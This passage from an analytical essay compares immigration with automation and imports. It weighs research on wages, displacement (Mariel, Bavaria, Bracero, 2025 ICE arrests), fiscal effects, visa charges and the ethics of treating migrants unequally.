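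Borjas also doubts that the gains are real because no rich country has opened its borders to collect them. But by his own figures, open borders would cut the wages of workers in rich countries by 39 percent, even with no damage to institutions. Those workers vote, so governments could have good political reasons to refuse a change that greatly raises world income.

### The people who stay behind

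When workers leave a poor country, those who stay face less competition, so their wages tend to rise, while employers and landowners lose. One study that Clemens cites found that emigration to the United States between 1970 and 2000 may have raised wages in Mexico by 8 percent.

When doctors, teachers and engineers emigrate, the people who depend on their skills could still suffer. Clemens notes that the African countries that lose the most doctors and nurses have better health than others, but this may be because countries with good medical schools have both healthier people and more doctors who can leave. The chance to emigrate can also encourage people to train, and some of them then stay, which seems to have offset a substantial part of the loss in several countries. Where the jobs abroad need little education, emigration can instead discourage schooling. In Mexico, some children left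 school early after a relative emigrated.

Even where the emigration of skilled workers harms their home country, keeping them there may be a poor remedy. A 10 percent tax on a Filipino nurse's earnings abroad would raise about $40,000 over ten years. That could pay to train three more nurses in the Philippines, where training one can cost less than $12,000.

Migrants also send money home, nearly $400 billion a year worldwide when Clemens wrote. This gives families who stay behind a share of the place premium, but it doesn't add to the total gain because it comes out of wages already counted.

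### Whose gains count

In the invented country, how migrants compare with machines depends on whom we count. The table keeps the earlier assumptions that a machine costs $35,000 a year and that a migrant would earn $12,500 at home. It omits smaller effects on the people migrants leave behind.

| | Migrants | Machines with native owners | Machines with foreign owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natives together | +$7.5 million | +$157.5 million | +$7.5 million |
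| Migrants or foreign owners | +$375 million | – | +$150 million |
| Everyone | +$382.5 million | +$157.5 million | +$157.5 million |

A machine owned by natives is preferable to a migrant if only gains to natives count. But employing the migrant means the world gives up only the $12,500 of work that person would have done at home, while the machine uses $35,000 worth of resources, so the migrant is preferable if gains to everyone count.

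In *Reframing the Immigration Debate*, Borjas chooses to count only the effects on natives. He thinks this goal has dominated the American immigration debate throughout the country's history, but he accepts that reasonable people may choose another. A government owes its own citizens something that it doesn't owe everyone. But the distinction between natives and migrants is hard to maintain, because many migrants become citizens. Their children are natives from birth, so counting only natives would include a daughter's wages and leave out her mother's, even if both worked in the same shop.

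Clemens suspects that economists neglect migrants' gains because they have long measured the success of nations rather than of people. Of the Haitians in Haiti or the United States who live on more than $10 a day, four out of five are in the United States. A study of Haiti's economy would miss most of this escape from poverty because it happened in the United States.

Migrants' gains can be given some weight without being weighted equally. Suppose a dollar to a native worker counts 1.5 times as much as a dollar to an owner, and a dollar to a migrant counts for nothing. Immigration then does $60 million worth of net harm in the invented country. The result turns positive once a migrant's dollar counts for more than 16 cents of an owner's dollar, so a person who cares this much about native workers would have to value migrants' gains below that level to reject this immigration on economic grounds.

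## What happens to native workers when migrants arrive or leave

Borjas's estimate of the immigration surplus assumes that wages fall by 0.3 percent when the workforce grows by 1 percent. This is hard to check against data because migrants tend to settle where work is plentiful, which can hide any fall in wages they cause. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which political events suddenly brought migrants to a place or removed them.

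### Cubans in Miami

In April 1980, Fidel Castro announced that Cubans who wanted to emigrate could leave from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 people sailed to Florida within months. Roughly half settled in Miami, where they added about 7 percent to the workforce.

David Card's *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (1990) compared Miami with Atlanta, Houston, Los Angeles and Tampa. It found that the boatlift had virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers, including Cubans who had arrived earlier. Borjas's figures imply an average fall in wages of about 2 percent, which could easily go undetected in a survey of one city. But most of the newcomers had little schooling, so the fall should have been larger among workers like them.

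Borjas looked for that larger fall in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos* (2017). About 60 percent of the newcomers had not finished high school, and they increased the number of such workers in Miami by almost 20 percent. He studied non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 59 who had not finished high school either. Their wages fell by 10 to 30 percent relative to those in other cities and took most of the decade to recover.

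But only about 20 men a year in the survey fitted this description. Giovanni Peri and Vasil Yasenov (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, added women, younger workers and non-Cuban Hispanics, and found no significant fall. Borjas had left Hispanics out because the survey did not yet record where people were born, so some of them could have been recent immigrants.

Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt (2019), in *The Labor Market Effects of Refugee Waves*, noticed that from 1980 the survey included many more low-income black men in Miami, for reasons unrelated to the boatlift. Suppose the white men in a sample earn $10 an hour and the black men earn $7. If the share of black men rises from 30 to 60 percent, the average wage falls from $9.10 to $8.20, or about 10 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. Clemens and Hunt concluded that the change in the sample was large enough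 to explain why Borjas and Card disagree. Borjas replied that wages still fell after he adjusted for race.

An adjustment of this kind is unreliable with a sample of only 20 men a year. The boatlift is good evidence that a sudden 7 percent increase in workers need not lower wages across a city, but we can't tell from it what happened to the men who had not finished high school.

### Commuters who spent their pay at home

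The Cubans rented homes and bought food in Miami, which created work for other people. Czech commuters in Germany spent much less where they worked. From 1991, Germany allowed Czechs to work in a strip of Bavaria along the border but not to live there. By mid-1992, they held up to a tenth of the jobs in some of the places closest to the border.

Christian Dustmann, Uta Schönberg and Jan Stuhler's *Labor Supply Shocks, Native Wages, and the Adjustment of Local Employment* (2017) uses social security records that cover most German employees, so it avoids Borjas's problem of a tiny sample. An increase in commuters equal to 1 percent of local jobs reduced native wages by about 0.13 percent and native employment by about 0.93 percent over three years. In a town with 10,000 jobs, 100 more commuters would mean about 93 fewer natives in work.

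Wages fell less than half as much as Borjas's figures predict, but his model leaves out the greater harm, the loss of jobs, because it assumes that everyone keeps a job. Few Germans were laid off. Instead, employers hired fewer natives from other areas and fewer who were out of work. Some of those who would have moved to the town presumably found jobs elsewhere, so the national loss was probably smaller than 93 jobs. Wages fell most for young workers, and employment fell most for older workers.

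This is some of the strongest evidence that migrants can displace natives, though it comes from an unusual kind of migration. If 100 migrants living in a town each spend $15,000 a year at local businesses, and each local job requires $50,000 of annual sales, their spending supports 30 jobs. Commuters who shop at home support few of these jobs, and so do machines and foreign factories.

The Bavarian inflow was also very fast, which gave natives little time to move into different work. In *Immigrants' Effect on Native Workers*, Mette Foged and Giovanni Peri (2016) studied a slower inflow. From 1986 to 1998, Denmark spread refugees across the country with little regard to where the jobs were. Where more refugees settled, less-educated Danes moved out of manual jobs and into work that depends more on communication, where native Danish speakers have an advantage. Their wages stayed the same or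 rose. Young workers and those new to their jobs were the most likely to switch. Foged and Peri followed the same workers for years, so changes in who was in the sample could not distort their results, as they may have distorted Borjas's.

### What happened when the braceros left

If migrants lower wages, sending them away should raise wages. The United States tried this at the end of 1964 by closing the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican men to work on American farms since 1942. Nearly half a million seasonal workers lost access to these jobs. The government expected farms to pay Americans more and hire more of them.

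*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel, 2018) compares states where braceros had done more than a fifth of seasonal farm work with states that had used fewer or none. Farm wages followed much the same path in all of them, whereas if the government had been right, pay should have risen fastest in the states that lost the most workers. Employment of American farm workers did not rise in the states that had relied on braceros.

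Growers had adapted in other ways. California's canning tomatoes went from being picked almost entirely by hand in the early 1960s to being harvested almost entirely by machine by the end of the decade. Growers of cotton and sugar beets also mechanised, while growers of crops that no machine could yet pick, such as asparagus and lettuce, often produced less.

The option of buying a machine limits how much a shortage of workers can raise wages. Suppose lettuce pickers cost a grower $30,000 per harvest and a machine could do the same work for $33,000. If half the pickers leave the country, those who remain can ask for up to 10 percent more before the grower buys the machine. Where no machine exists, the limit is how much shoppers will pay for lettuce before they switch to something else or to imported lettuce.

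### Arrests and jobs in 2025

The United States began a much more abrupt removal of migrants in 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people living in the country illegally, made roughly 380,000 arrests between January 2025 and February 2026. Much of the campaign took place in public, through workplace raids and street arrests. Supporters argued that it would free up jobs for Americans.

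*Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0* (Cox and East, 2026) divides the United States into 58 areas, mostly states. Arrests rose in every area, but in some they roughly doubled within a month. Cox and East used a monthly government survey to compare employment in those areas with employment where arrests rose more gradually. The survey does not ask about legal status, so they treated working-age immigrants with no education beyond high school as "likely undocumented", although some are in the country legally.

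In the current version of their study, Cox and East find that likely undocumented men and US-born men became less likely to work where arrests surged. *The ICE Effect*, their guide to the results, puts the fall at 2.5 percent for likely undocumented men and 0.54 percent for US-born men per 1,000 arrests. That amounts to seven likely undocumented men and nine US-born men stopping work for each arrest. Men who kept their jobs did not get higher wages.

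The estimate for US-born men has changed a lot. In the April 2026 version, Cox and East found no significant effect on US-born workers as a whole in the four industries they focused on, but they did find a 1.3 percent fall among US-born men with no education beyond high school, or about one man per arrest. The figure of nine per arrest covers US-born men more broadly, and is large mainly because there are so many of them. If 9,000 men are 0.54 percent of the total, a typical area has about 1.7 million US-born men in work. If the true fall were 0.1 percent, which would be very hard to detect in a survey, the figure would be below two per arrest.

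Small errors grow when an estimate is extended to a whole state. Immigration Research Initiative's *ICE Arrests Result in a Decline in State Level Employment* projects that if ICE arrested 1 percent of the immigrant men most at risk in California, or 15,600 men, another 615,000 immigrant men, nearly 40 percent of the group, would stop working. In Colorado, the same method projects that 2,700 men would stop working after 1,000 arrests. The projections seem to assume that each additional 1,000 arrests lowers employment by the same percentage in a large state as in a small one, which is hard to believe.

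### From 668,000 lost jobs to a smaller estimate

Payroll records cover nearly all formal jobs, so they can be used to check the survey. Escobari, Seyal and Beach (2026), in *Shock, awe, and economic fallout*, used estimates based on such records to compare the 86 cities where arrests rose most in early 2025 with 255 others. They concluded that the surge in arrests had reduced employment by 668,000 jobs, or 13 for each additional arrest. Payroll records do not show where workers were born, so Escobari and her colleagues applied Cox and East's April results and estimated that US-born workers had held between 51,000 and 297,000 of the lost jobs.

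The same research group has since revised this estimate sharply in Brookings' *Beyond arrests*.

| | Original | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Cities counted as having a surge | 86 | 64 |
| Employment shortfall after six months | 1.48% (in 51 cities) | 0.43% |
| Jobs lost per additional arrest after six months | 30 | 4 |
| Share of lost jobs that US-born workers would have held | 8–44% | About half |

Employment swung more over the year in the cities without a surge, which tended to be smaller, but the original comparison treated seasonal swings as the same everywhere. The update corrects for this and for the fact that employment had been growing faster in the surge cities. The remaining shortfall is unlikely to be chance, because when the researchers picked surge cities at random, they got an effect of similar size in only one of 200 attempts. Among the 11 cities they could follow for 11 months,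 the shortfall had grown to 0.69 percent.

The figure of 668,000 is therefore probably much too high, although the update still finds a loss. In a city with 3 million workers, the new estimate amounts to about 13,000 fewer jobs. It implies that about two US-born workers lost or missed out on a job for each arrest, far fewer than the nine men in Cox and East's current count. The two studies cover different areas and count arrests differently, so the difference between their estimates does not show which is wrong. Both found that jobs for US-born workers fell, and neither supports the promise that arrests would free up jobs for them.

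### Why US-born workers lost jobs too

Arresting a migrant didn't always create an opening for a US-born worker, because the two groups often do different parts of the same job. On a building site, many of the labourers and roofers are immigrants, while more of the electricians and plumbers are US-born. When a contractor can't find labourers, the building goes up late or not at all, and the contractor needs fewer electricians.

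A firm can also lose far more workers than the ones ICE arrests. Escobari and colleagues report that after ICE arrested about 70 people at a meatpacking plant in Omaha in 2025, many of the other workers stayed home and output fell by nearly 70 percent. Brookings found larger job losses in cities where ICE made more arrests in public than in cities where it mostly took people from jails, out of sight. Fear would explain this difference better than the removal of workers would, since both kinds of arrest remove people.

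Frightened people also spend less. In Los Angeles neighbourhoods with many foreign-born residents, spending fell by 20 to 25 percent after enforcement was announced, according to research by Lester, Wilson and Knaap that Brookings describes. Escobari and colleagues attribute job losses in arts and entertainment, which employs few undocumented workers, to customers staying away. But they measured those losses with their original method, and activity at theatres, stadiums and building sites varies strongly by season, so their estimates for particular industries may also be too high.

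### Whether a lasting reduction would help natives

Jason Richwine of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, thinks these studies came too soon. In *The Labor Market Effects of Immigration Enforcement Under Trump* (2026), he argues that firms need time to invest in equipment and recruit Americans, and that few will do so if they expect migrants to return. He also argues that workers will not move to a booming region unless they believe the better pay there will last. In *The Employment Effects of Immigration Enforcement* (2026), Camarota and Richwine also call for a sustained policy of low immigration.

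Richwine points to an encouraging decline in the share of native-born men aged 25 to 54 without a college degree who had no job and were not looking for one. It fell from 15.7 percent in January 2025 to 14.6 percent by the spring of 2026. He does not claim that enforcement caused this, and a national trend cannot show whether it did. But Cox and East compare areas with each other, so they would miss any benefit to workers that reached every area equally, such as one from the near halt in illegal border crossings.

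Richwine is right that the 2025 results mostly show the effect of sudden, frightening raids. Reducing the number of work visas over ten years would cause less disruption. The Bavarian study also supports Richwine's claim that migrants discourage natives from moving to places with jobs.

The end of the Bracero programme is a better test of Richwine's argument, because it was permanent and farms had years to adjust. They did invest, as he expects, but the equipment they bought did the work that Americans were supposed to get. The immigration quotas of the 1920s also lasted for years, and Ran Abramitzky and colleagues (2023) studied them in *The Effect of Immigration Restrictions on Local Labor Markets*. US-born workers in areas that lost more immigrants did not move into better-paid occupations than US-born workers elsewhere did. In cities, Americans from other regions replaced the missing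 Europeans, as did immigrants from Mexico and Canada, whom the quotas did not cover. Farmers bought more machinery, and mining shrank.

These comparisons could also miss a benefit shared by the whole country, but they are still evidence against the idea that natives gain most where the most migrants leave. East and colleagues studied Secure Communities, a deportation programme that began in 2008. Immigration Research Initiative reports that US-born workers were still worse off three years later.

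### Whether migrants slow automation

Some people who want less immigration accept that machines would do much of the work and see this as an advantage. They argue that cheap migrant labour lets firms put off investments that would make the country more productive.

Firms seem to choose between migrants and machines. Lewis (2011), in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, studied American metalworking and equipment factories in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Immigration had brought many more workers with little education to some cities than to others. Factories in the cities that received more of these workers had planned to automate about as much as factories elsewhere, but they installed less machinery for the amount they produced.

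This helps explain why wages often change so little. When migrants arrive, firms employ them instead of buying machines, so wages do not have to fall much for everyone to find work. When migrants leave, firms buy the machines and do not have to raise wages much. Lewis found, however, that the machines replaced the least-skilled workers but made workers with somewhat more education more productive. A worker with a high school diploma who would have run the new equipment may therefore lose a chance of better pay when a factory puts off buying it.

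Whether slower automation makes a country poorer depends on the cost of the machines. In the harvest example, a grower who loses the pickers and replaces them with a machine spends $3,000 more to bring in the same crop, so the country is no more productive. Shmuel San's *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (2023) suggests that American growers lost in this way when the Bracero programme ended. San used farm values to judge the effect on owners, and concluded that they were worse off despite the new technology.

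A shortage of workers could still bring benefits later if it leads people to invent better machines. San found that patents rose sharply for the crops that had relied most on braceros. If the cost of a machine falls from $33,000 to $20,000 per harvest, every grower eventually benefits, but no single grower would have counted that benefit when deciding whether to buy the first model. This is the best argument for letting labour become scarce, though a government could also pay for the research directly. Engineers at the University of California developed the tomato harvester before the braceros left.

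The argument is also limited to migrants whose work machines could do. Skilled migrants often invent things. Jennifer Hunt and Marjolaine Gauthier-Loiselle (2010), in *How Much Does Immigration Boost Innovation?*, estimate that when immigrant graduates' share of the American population rises by one percentage point, patents per person rise by 9 to 18 percent. A government that wanted faster automation would have a reason to admit more engineers even if it admitted fewer farm workers.

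### Which workers lose, and how much

Workers lose most when new migrants can easily do their jobs, and those workers are often earlier migrants. They tend to have similar skills to the new arrivals, work in the same trades and speak the language less well than people born in the country. In *Rethinking the Effect of Immigration on Wages*, Gianmarco Ottaviano and Giovanni Peri (2012) estimate that, in the long run, immigration to the United States between 1990 and 2006 raised the average wage of US-born workers by 0.6 percent and lowered that of earlier immigrants by 6.7 percent.

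These estimates depend on how much immigrants differ from US-born workers with the same education, and Borjas thinks they differ little. If he is right, more of the loss falls on US-born workers who did not finish high school. In *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017), the National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and concluded that immigration has a very small effect on overall native-born wages over ten years or more. It found that any losses are most likely among earlier immigrants and people who did not finish high school.

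The harm from machines and imports makes a useful comparison, though the rows below measure changes of very different sizes.

| Change | Effect on employment | Effect on wages |
|---|---|---|
| One more robot per 1,000 American workers | Local share with a job: −0.39 percentage points | −0.77% locally |
| Chinese imports | Local share with a job: about −1 percentage point | Not directly comparable |
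| Czech commuters equal to 1% of local jobs | Native jobs: −0.93% | −0.13% |
| Cubans in Miami, adding 7% to the workforce | No clear effect | No clear effect overall; disputed for men who had not finished high school |
| US immigration, 1990–2006 | Not estimated | US-born: +0.6%; earlier immigrants: −6.7% |

Local workers lost about six jobs for each robot a firm installed in their area, and about one for each Czech commuter. Card detected no job losses from the arrival of Cubans in Miami. Chinese imports did more harm than robots or most of these migrations, largely because they closed whole factories. Migrants more often affect whom a firm hires next, so the losses are harder to see and usually smaller for each person.

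US-born workers can gain on average while immigrants already living in the country lose. If earlier immigrants made up a tenth of the workforce and earned the same as everyone else, Ottaviano and Peri's figures would give an average wage change of −0.13 percent across both groups. US-born workers would each gain a little, and their total gain would be about as large as earlier immigrants' total loss.

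## Taxes, public services and charges on entry

Natives' gain from migration also depends on the government's budget, which the immigration surplus leaves out. Unlike machines, migrants may pay income tax, send children to school and draw pensions.

In the invented country, 10,000 migrants produced a surplus of $7.5 million a year for natives, or $750 per migrant. If each migrant pays $1,000 a year more in taxes than their public services cost, natives gain $17.5 million a year. If each pays $1,000 less than those services cost, natives lose $2.5 million a year.

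### What migrants pay and what they cost

The National Academies estimated in 2017 how much a new immigrant and their descendants would add to or take from American public budgets over 75 years, discounting future amounts by 3 percent a year. The table covers people who arrive aged 25 to 64. Its first two columns of figures use the favourable assumptions.

| Education | Immigrant | Descendants | Total, favourable assumptions | Total, unfavourable assumptions |
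|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | −$198,000 | −$26,000 | −$225,000 | −$322,000 |
| High school diploma | −$50,000 | +$8,000 | −$42,000 | −$198,000 |
| Some college | +$99,000 | +$58,000 | +$157,000 | −$63,000 |
| Bachelor's degree | +$366,000 | +$138,000 | +$504,000 | +$181,000 |
| More than a bachelor's degree | +$805,000 | +$190,000 | +$994,000 | +$523,000 |

The last two columns differ in two assumptions. One is whether an extra resident raises spending on things like defence. A single migrant does not, but the National Academies think it is less reasonable to assume this for large numbers of migrants. Assigning each migrant an average share of that spending cuts the estimate for the average recent immigrant, of any age, from $259,000 to $173,000.

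The other assumption is about how the government will manage its budget. The favourable column follows official projections in which some spending grows more slowly and some taxes grow faster. Without those changes, the average falls from $259,000 to $77,000, and descendants cost more than they pay. With both unfavourable assumptions, the average immigrant costs $36,000. Part of that cost arises because the government spends more than it collects, so many natives would also show a net cost.

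Immigrants' descendants cost the government money at first, because it pays for their schooling decades before it collects their taxes. But they tend to be better educated than their parents. The National Academies predict that 17 percent of the American-born children of an immigrant without a high school diploma will also fail to get one, compared with 29 percent of similar children of an American-born parent.

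The economist Bryan Caplan has used these estimates to argue that even low-skilled immigrants are a net benefit to the budget if they arrive young. The Center for Immigration Studies disputes this in *The National Academies Did Not Say that Young, Low-Skill Immigrants Are a Fiscal Benefit*. Under favourable assumptions, the figure for the least educated group arriving before age 25 is positive, at $35,000. But the National Academies classified these young people by their parents' education and expected many of them to get more schooling than their parents had. The figure therefore describes the children of poorly educated parents, and is of little use for estimating the fiscal effect of a 22-year-old who has already left school without a diploma. It is also negative under either of the less favourable assumptions.

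Immigrants can be a net fiscal benefit overall even if some groups of them are a net cost, because highly educated immigrants pay enough to outweigh the cost of the others. Findings from two research groups with different politics can therefore both be right. The Cato Institute, which favours more immigration, used the National Academies' model and found that immigrants are a net fiscal benefit. The Manhattan Institute found that immigrants without college degrees, and those who arrive after their mid-fifties, are a net cost.

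Christian Dustmann and Tommaso Frattini found in *The Fiscal Effects of Immigration to the UK* (2014) that European immigrants who had arrived since 2000 paid about £20 billion more in taxes between 2001 and 2011 than they received in benefits and services. For recent arrivals from elsewhere, the difference was about £5 billion. However, most of these immigrants were young workers whom other countries had educated, and these ten-year figures include little of what Britain will spend on their pensions and health care in old age.

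### Which government gains and which one pays

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress, studied the sharp rise in immigration to the United States that began in 2021. In *Effects of the Immigration Surge on the Federal Budget and the Economy* (2024), it estimated that 8.7 million additional immigrants would reduce federal deficits by $0.9 trillion between 2024 and 2034. They would add $1.2 trillion to revenue and $0.3 trillion to spending on benefits and interest. If Congress also increased funding for schools, infrastructure and similar programmes in line with population growth, that would cost another $0.2 trillion.

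CBO's *Effects of the Surge in Immigration on State and Local Budgets* found that the surge raised state and local governments' costs more than their tax revenue in 2023, mainly because of schools, shelter and border security. The Franklin Observer's *Immigration surge cost state, local governments $9 billion in 2023* reports that about 4.3 million recent arrivals paid $10.1 billion in state and local taxes and received services worth $19.3 billion, a net cost of $9.2 billion, or about $2,100 each. PhillyVoice reports a similar net cost of $9.8 billion on a wider measure that includes effects on property taxes and the local economy.

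The federal government could apparently afford to cover these local losses, since it is expected to gain an average of about $80 billion a year. But the forecast ends in 2034, before most of these immigrants reach retirement age.

Reducing immigration increases federal deficits. In February 2026, CBO estimated that the Trump administration's immigration enforcement would add $500 billion to deficits over ten years (Treasury & Risk, 2026). CBO also expects 2.4 million fewer working-age people in 2035 than it did a year earlier, because of both enforcement and falling birth rates (Fortune, 2026).

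### The best policy for natives alone

If low-skilled migrants cost the government money, it could admit fewer of them or change what they pay and receive. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2019), in *What is the Optimal Immigration Policy?*, compare these options. They count only the welfare of natives, an assumption they call "cold-hearted" in their VoxEU summary of the version published in 2020.

In one model, workers have either high or low skills, and the government taxes high earners to help low earners. Foreigners come if they would be at least as well off as at home. Each arrival makes public services more crowded, so the government has to spend more to maintain them.

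Suppose first that the government can tax migrants differently from natives and exclude them from benefits. It should then let in anyone who pays for the crowding they cause in public services. If public services cost $10,000 a year per native and 93 percent of that spending is on services that get crowded, the charge is $9,300 a year. Guerreiro and colleagues use roughly this percentage for the United States, treating all public spending except the military as subject to crowding. With this charge in place, a quota would only keep out people willing to cover their cost to natives. If the government wants fewer migrants, a higher charge is better than a quota because it raises money.

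The best charge also depends on how migrants affect wages. Low-skilled migrants widen the gap between low and high pay among natives, which makes it harder for the government to help low earners without discouraging high earners from working. High-skilled migrants narrow the gap. The government should therefore charge low-skilled migrants more than the cost of crowding and high-skilled migrants less.

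Suppose the government must treat migrants and natives alike. If it gives each low earner $8,000 a year more in benefits and services than they pay in tax, each low-skilled migrant also costs it $8,000. High earners lose $1.30 for each dollar moved, as before, so they lose $10,400. In the invented country, natives gain only about $750 from the migrant's work. The migrant gains $37,500 by moving and would gladly pay the $8,000, but the government cannot charge migrants without also charging low-skilled natives. A government that cares only about natives would therefore ban low-skilled immigration but set no limit on high-skilled immigrants, who pay more than they receive.

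Milton Friedman made a similar argument in 1977, when he distinguished free immigration to jobs from free immigration to welfare. The ban follows only if the government redistributes to low earners, because a government that gave them only what they paid for would have no fiscal reason to keep more of them out.

Guerreiro and colleagues also calculated the best immigration policy for the United States between 1994 and 2008. According to their VoxEU summary, if the government can treat migrants differently, the best total is close to actual immigration, but with more high-skilled and fewer low-skilled people. The 2019 version put the best total at almost twice the level of the 1990s, so the result about the mix of skills seems more reliable than the result about the total.

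In the 2019 calculation, there would be no immigration if the government had to treat everyone alike. The government would ban low-skilled workers, and high taxes would keep high-skilled workers away. This result is fragile, because if high-skilled workers valued life in their home countries just 5 percent less, about one would arrive for every five natives.

Most real policies fall between these two cases. In the United States, for example, many legal immigrants must wait five years for certain benefits for poor people. The model has only one generation, so it also leaves out migrants' children. Including them would strengthen the case for admitting people with a high school diploma, but in the National Academies' estimates, the least educated group would still not produce a net gain.

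### Charging migrants to compensate natives

In the invented country, owners of capital gain barely more than native workers lose, so taxing owners could hardly pay for full compensation. But native workers together lose $13,500 a year per migrant, while each migrant gains $37,500. If each migrant paid $13,500 a year, the government could compensate native workers in full without taxing owners, and each migrant would still be $24,000 a year better off than at home.

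A fixed charge also does little to discourage migrants from working after they arrive, since they owe the same amount whatever they earn. It deters only people who would gain less than the charge by moving. The government would still need to identify the natives who lose from migration, which is as hard as identifying the workers who lose from automation.

In *The Challenge of Immigration* (2011), Gary Becker, a Nobel laureate in economics, proposed selling the right to immigrate for perhaps $50,000, with loans for people who could not pay at once. A million buyers a year would raise $50 billion. In the invented country, $50,000 would cover a migrant's share of native workers' losses for just under four years. By then, new investment might have restored part of those workers' wages. The fee would also cover the net fiscal cost of an immigrant with a high school diploma under the National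 Academies' favourable assumptions, but less than a quarter of the cost of one without a diploma.

If the government sets a fixed price for visas, it does not know how many people will come, whereas in an auction it chooses the number of visas and the bids determine the price. Giovanni Peri proposed in 2012 that American employers should bid for permits to hire foreign workers. Employers usually have the money and know what a worker would be worth to them, but they may recover the cost by paying the migrant less. They also have more power over a worker who would lose the visa by leaving the job.

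Governments have adopted several charges of this general kind, and a few funds for the places where migrants settle.

| Measure | Amount | Use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| British health surcharge | £1,035 per adult per year | Health services | Began in 2015; this rate since February 2024 |
| British Immigration Skills Charge | £1,320 per worker per year for larger employers | Public funds; meant to encourage employers to train local staff | Began in 2017; this rate since December 2025 |
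| American training fee for H-1B visas, which are for skilled workers | $1,500 per application for larger employers | Half pays for training American workers | Began in 1998 at $500 |
| Additional H-1B payment | $100,000 for many new workers from abroad | Not reserved for workers who lose | Began in September 2025, initially for 12 months |
| American "Gold Card" | $1 million, plus a processing fee | Promoting American commerce and industry | Opened in December 2025 |
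| Singapore's levy on mid-skilled foreign workers | S$650 per month | General public funds | This rate since September 2025 |
| British Migration Impacts Fund | Financed by £50 on visa applications | Local public services | Began in 2009; closed in 2010 |
| English Controlling Migration Fund | £100 million over four years | Councils with many recent arrivals | Ended in 2020 |

A family of two adults and two children with five-year British visas would owe about £18,000 in health surcharges, including £776 a year for each child. Migrants who work also pay the taxes that finance the health service, so critics say they pay twice. The government usually answers that, unlike most residents, recent arrivals have not paid those taxes in earlier years.

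An employer levy can help native workers even if they receive none of the money, because it makes migrants more expensive to hire, much as a robot tax makes machines more expensive. Most of these measures rely on that effect or just raise revenue. The American training fee comes closest to compensation, but a worker who loses a job to an immigrant has no right to a payment from it. Half of the $1,500 fee goes to training, which is $250 a year over a three-year visa.

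Towns pay for schools and shelter, while much of the tax goes to the national government. The local funds addressed this problem, but both were small and temporary. A permanent grant that rose automatically with the number of arrivals would protect towns better than a fund that each new government can close.

### Why migration has no adjustment programme

Workers who lose from migration have no general equivalent of Trade Adjustment Assistance, partly because it would be hard to say who qualifies. When imports close a factory, there is a list of people who worked there. But the Germans who missed out on jobs in the Bavarian border towns probably never knew that a commuter had taken their place, and no official could have found them.

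The people most likely to lose from immigration are earlier migrants, many of whom cannot vote. Supporters of immigration also have little reason to propose compensation that seems to concede that immigration harms workers, especially when many studies find small average effects. Opponents usually want fewer migrants rather than compensation.

Programmes for workers displaced by trade grew when supporters of trade agreements needed votes. Similarly, Congress created the American training fee in 1998 in the same law that temporarily raised the limit on H-1B visas. But Congress rarely passes large increases in legal immigration, so workers' representatives have few such chances to bargain.

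In *How Does Immigration Fit into the Future of the U.S. Labor Market?*, Orrenius, Zavodny and Gullo (2020) suggest combining more immigration for work with new programmes to help low-skilled natives and earlier immigrants, who bear most of the costs of immigration. If the programmes helped all low-paid workers, officials would not have to decide whose losses migrants had caused.

### Whether unequal treatment wrongs the migrant

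The policies that make compensation easiest require a government to treat migrants worse than their neighbours. Michael Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a democracy must not do this permanently. Guest workers obey its laws, pay its taxes and do its hardest jobs, so if they can never become citizens, citizens rule over them as a separate class. In Walzer's view, a country can decide how many people to admit, but it must give those who come to live and work there the chance to become equal members.

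Defenders of unequal terms reply that exclusion is worse for the migrant. Someone in the invented country who pays $13,500 a year and receives no benefits is still $24,000 better off than at home. If voters will admit low-skilled workers only on unequal terms, insisting on equality keeps those workers out. The legal scholar Howard Chang has defended guest-worker programmes on these grounds. Glen Weyl argued in 2018 that the Gulf monarchies, which admit huge numbers of migrants and give them few rights, do more to reduce global inequality relative to their size than rich Western democracies do.

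Martin Ruhs found evidence of this trade-off in *The Price of Rights* (2013), a study of labour immigration programmes in 46 countries. Programmes that admitted more workers tended to restrict some of their rights, especially for the low-skilled. This supports the claim that voters and governments treat numbers and rights as alternatives, but it cannot show that they have to. A government that could admit migrants on fair terms but refuses to cannot excuse unfair terms on the grounds that the only alternative it offers them is worse. That reasoning would justify almost any treatment that people were poor enough to accept.

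Even if we accept the reply, it justifies only restrictions that make natives more willing to admit migrants. Excluding new arrivals from cash benefits saves natives money. Tying a worker to one employer saves no public money, and it can hurt native workers too, because a migrant who cannot leave is easier to underpay. Singapore's rules go much further than excluding migrants from benefits. Low-paid migrants on work permits need official permission to marry a citizen or permanent resident, and many women on these permits have to leave the country if they become pregnant. Keeping migrants' children out of school would also be a poor way to save money, since educated children eventually pay more tax.

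A temporary charge is easier to defend than a lasting lower status. The government could collect a fixed sum over a migrant's first ten years, let them change jobs freely from the start, and afterwards give them the same benefits and path to citizenship as other permanent residents. This would meet much of Walzer's objection, because the migrant would have a secure route to equality. But natives would have to pay for the migrant's later benefits, so the government would have to raise the charge or admit fewer people with low expected earnings.

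## Whether a migrant is relevantly like a machine

The standard argument's fourth premise is that the arrival of a migrant is the same kind of change as the arrival of a machine or an import. The argument covers migration only if that premise is true. The main financial difference is who receives the gain. But many people who accept new machines and cheap imports oppose immigration for reasons that have little to do with money, so the premise must also hold on moral grounds.

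### The argument from consistency

Suppose a warehouse packer loses a job that paid $50,000 a year and finds one that pays $40,000. The packer loses $10,000 a year whether the old job went to a robot, a foreign warehouse or a migrant. Few people think this loss would justify banning the robot, and most economists would say the same about banning the import. If they are right, it is hard to see why the same loss would justify keeping out the migrant.

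Unlike the Kaldor-Hicks test, this argument works even if nobody knows whether total gains exceed total losses. But it rules out only one reason for excluding migrants, which is that they compete for jobs, and there could be others.

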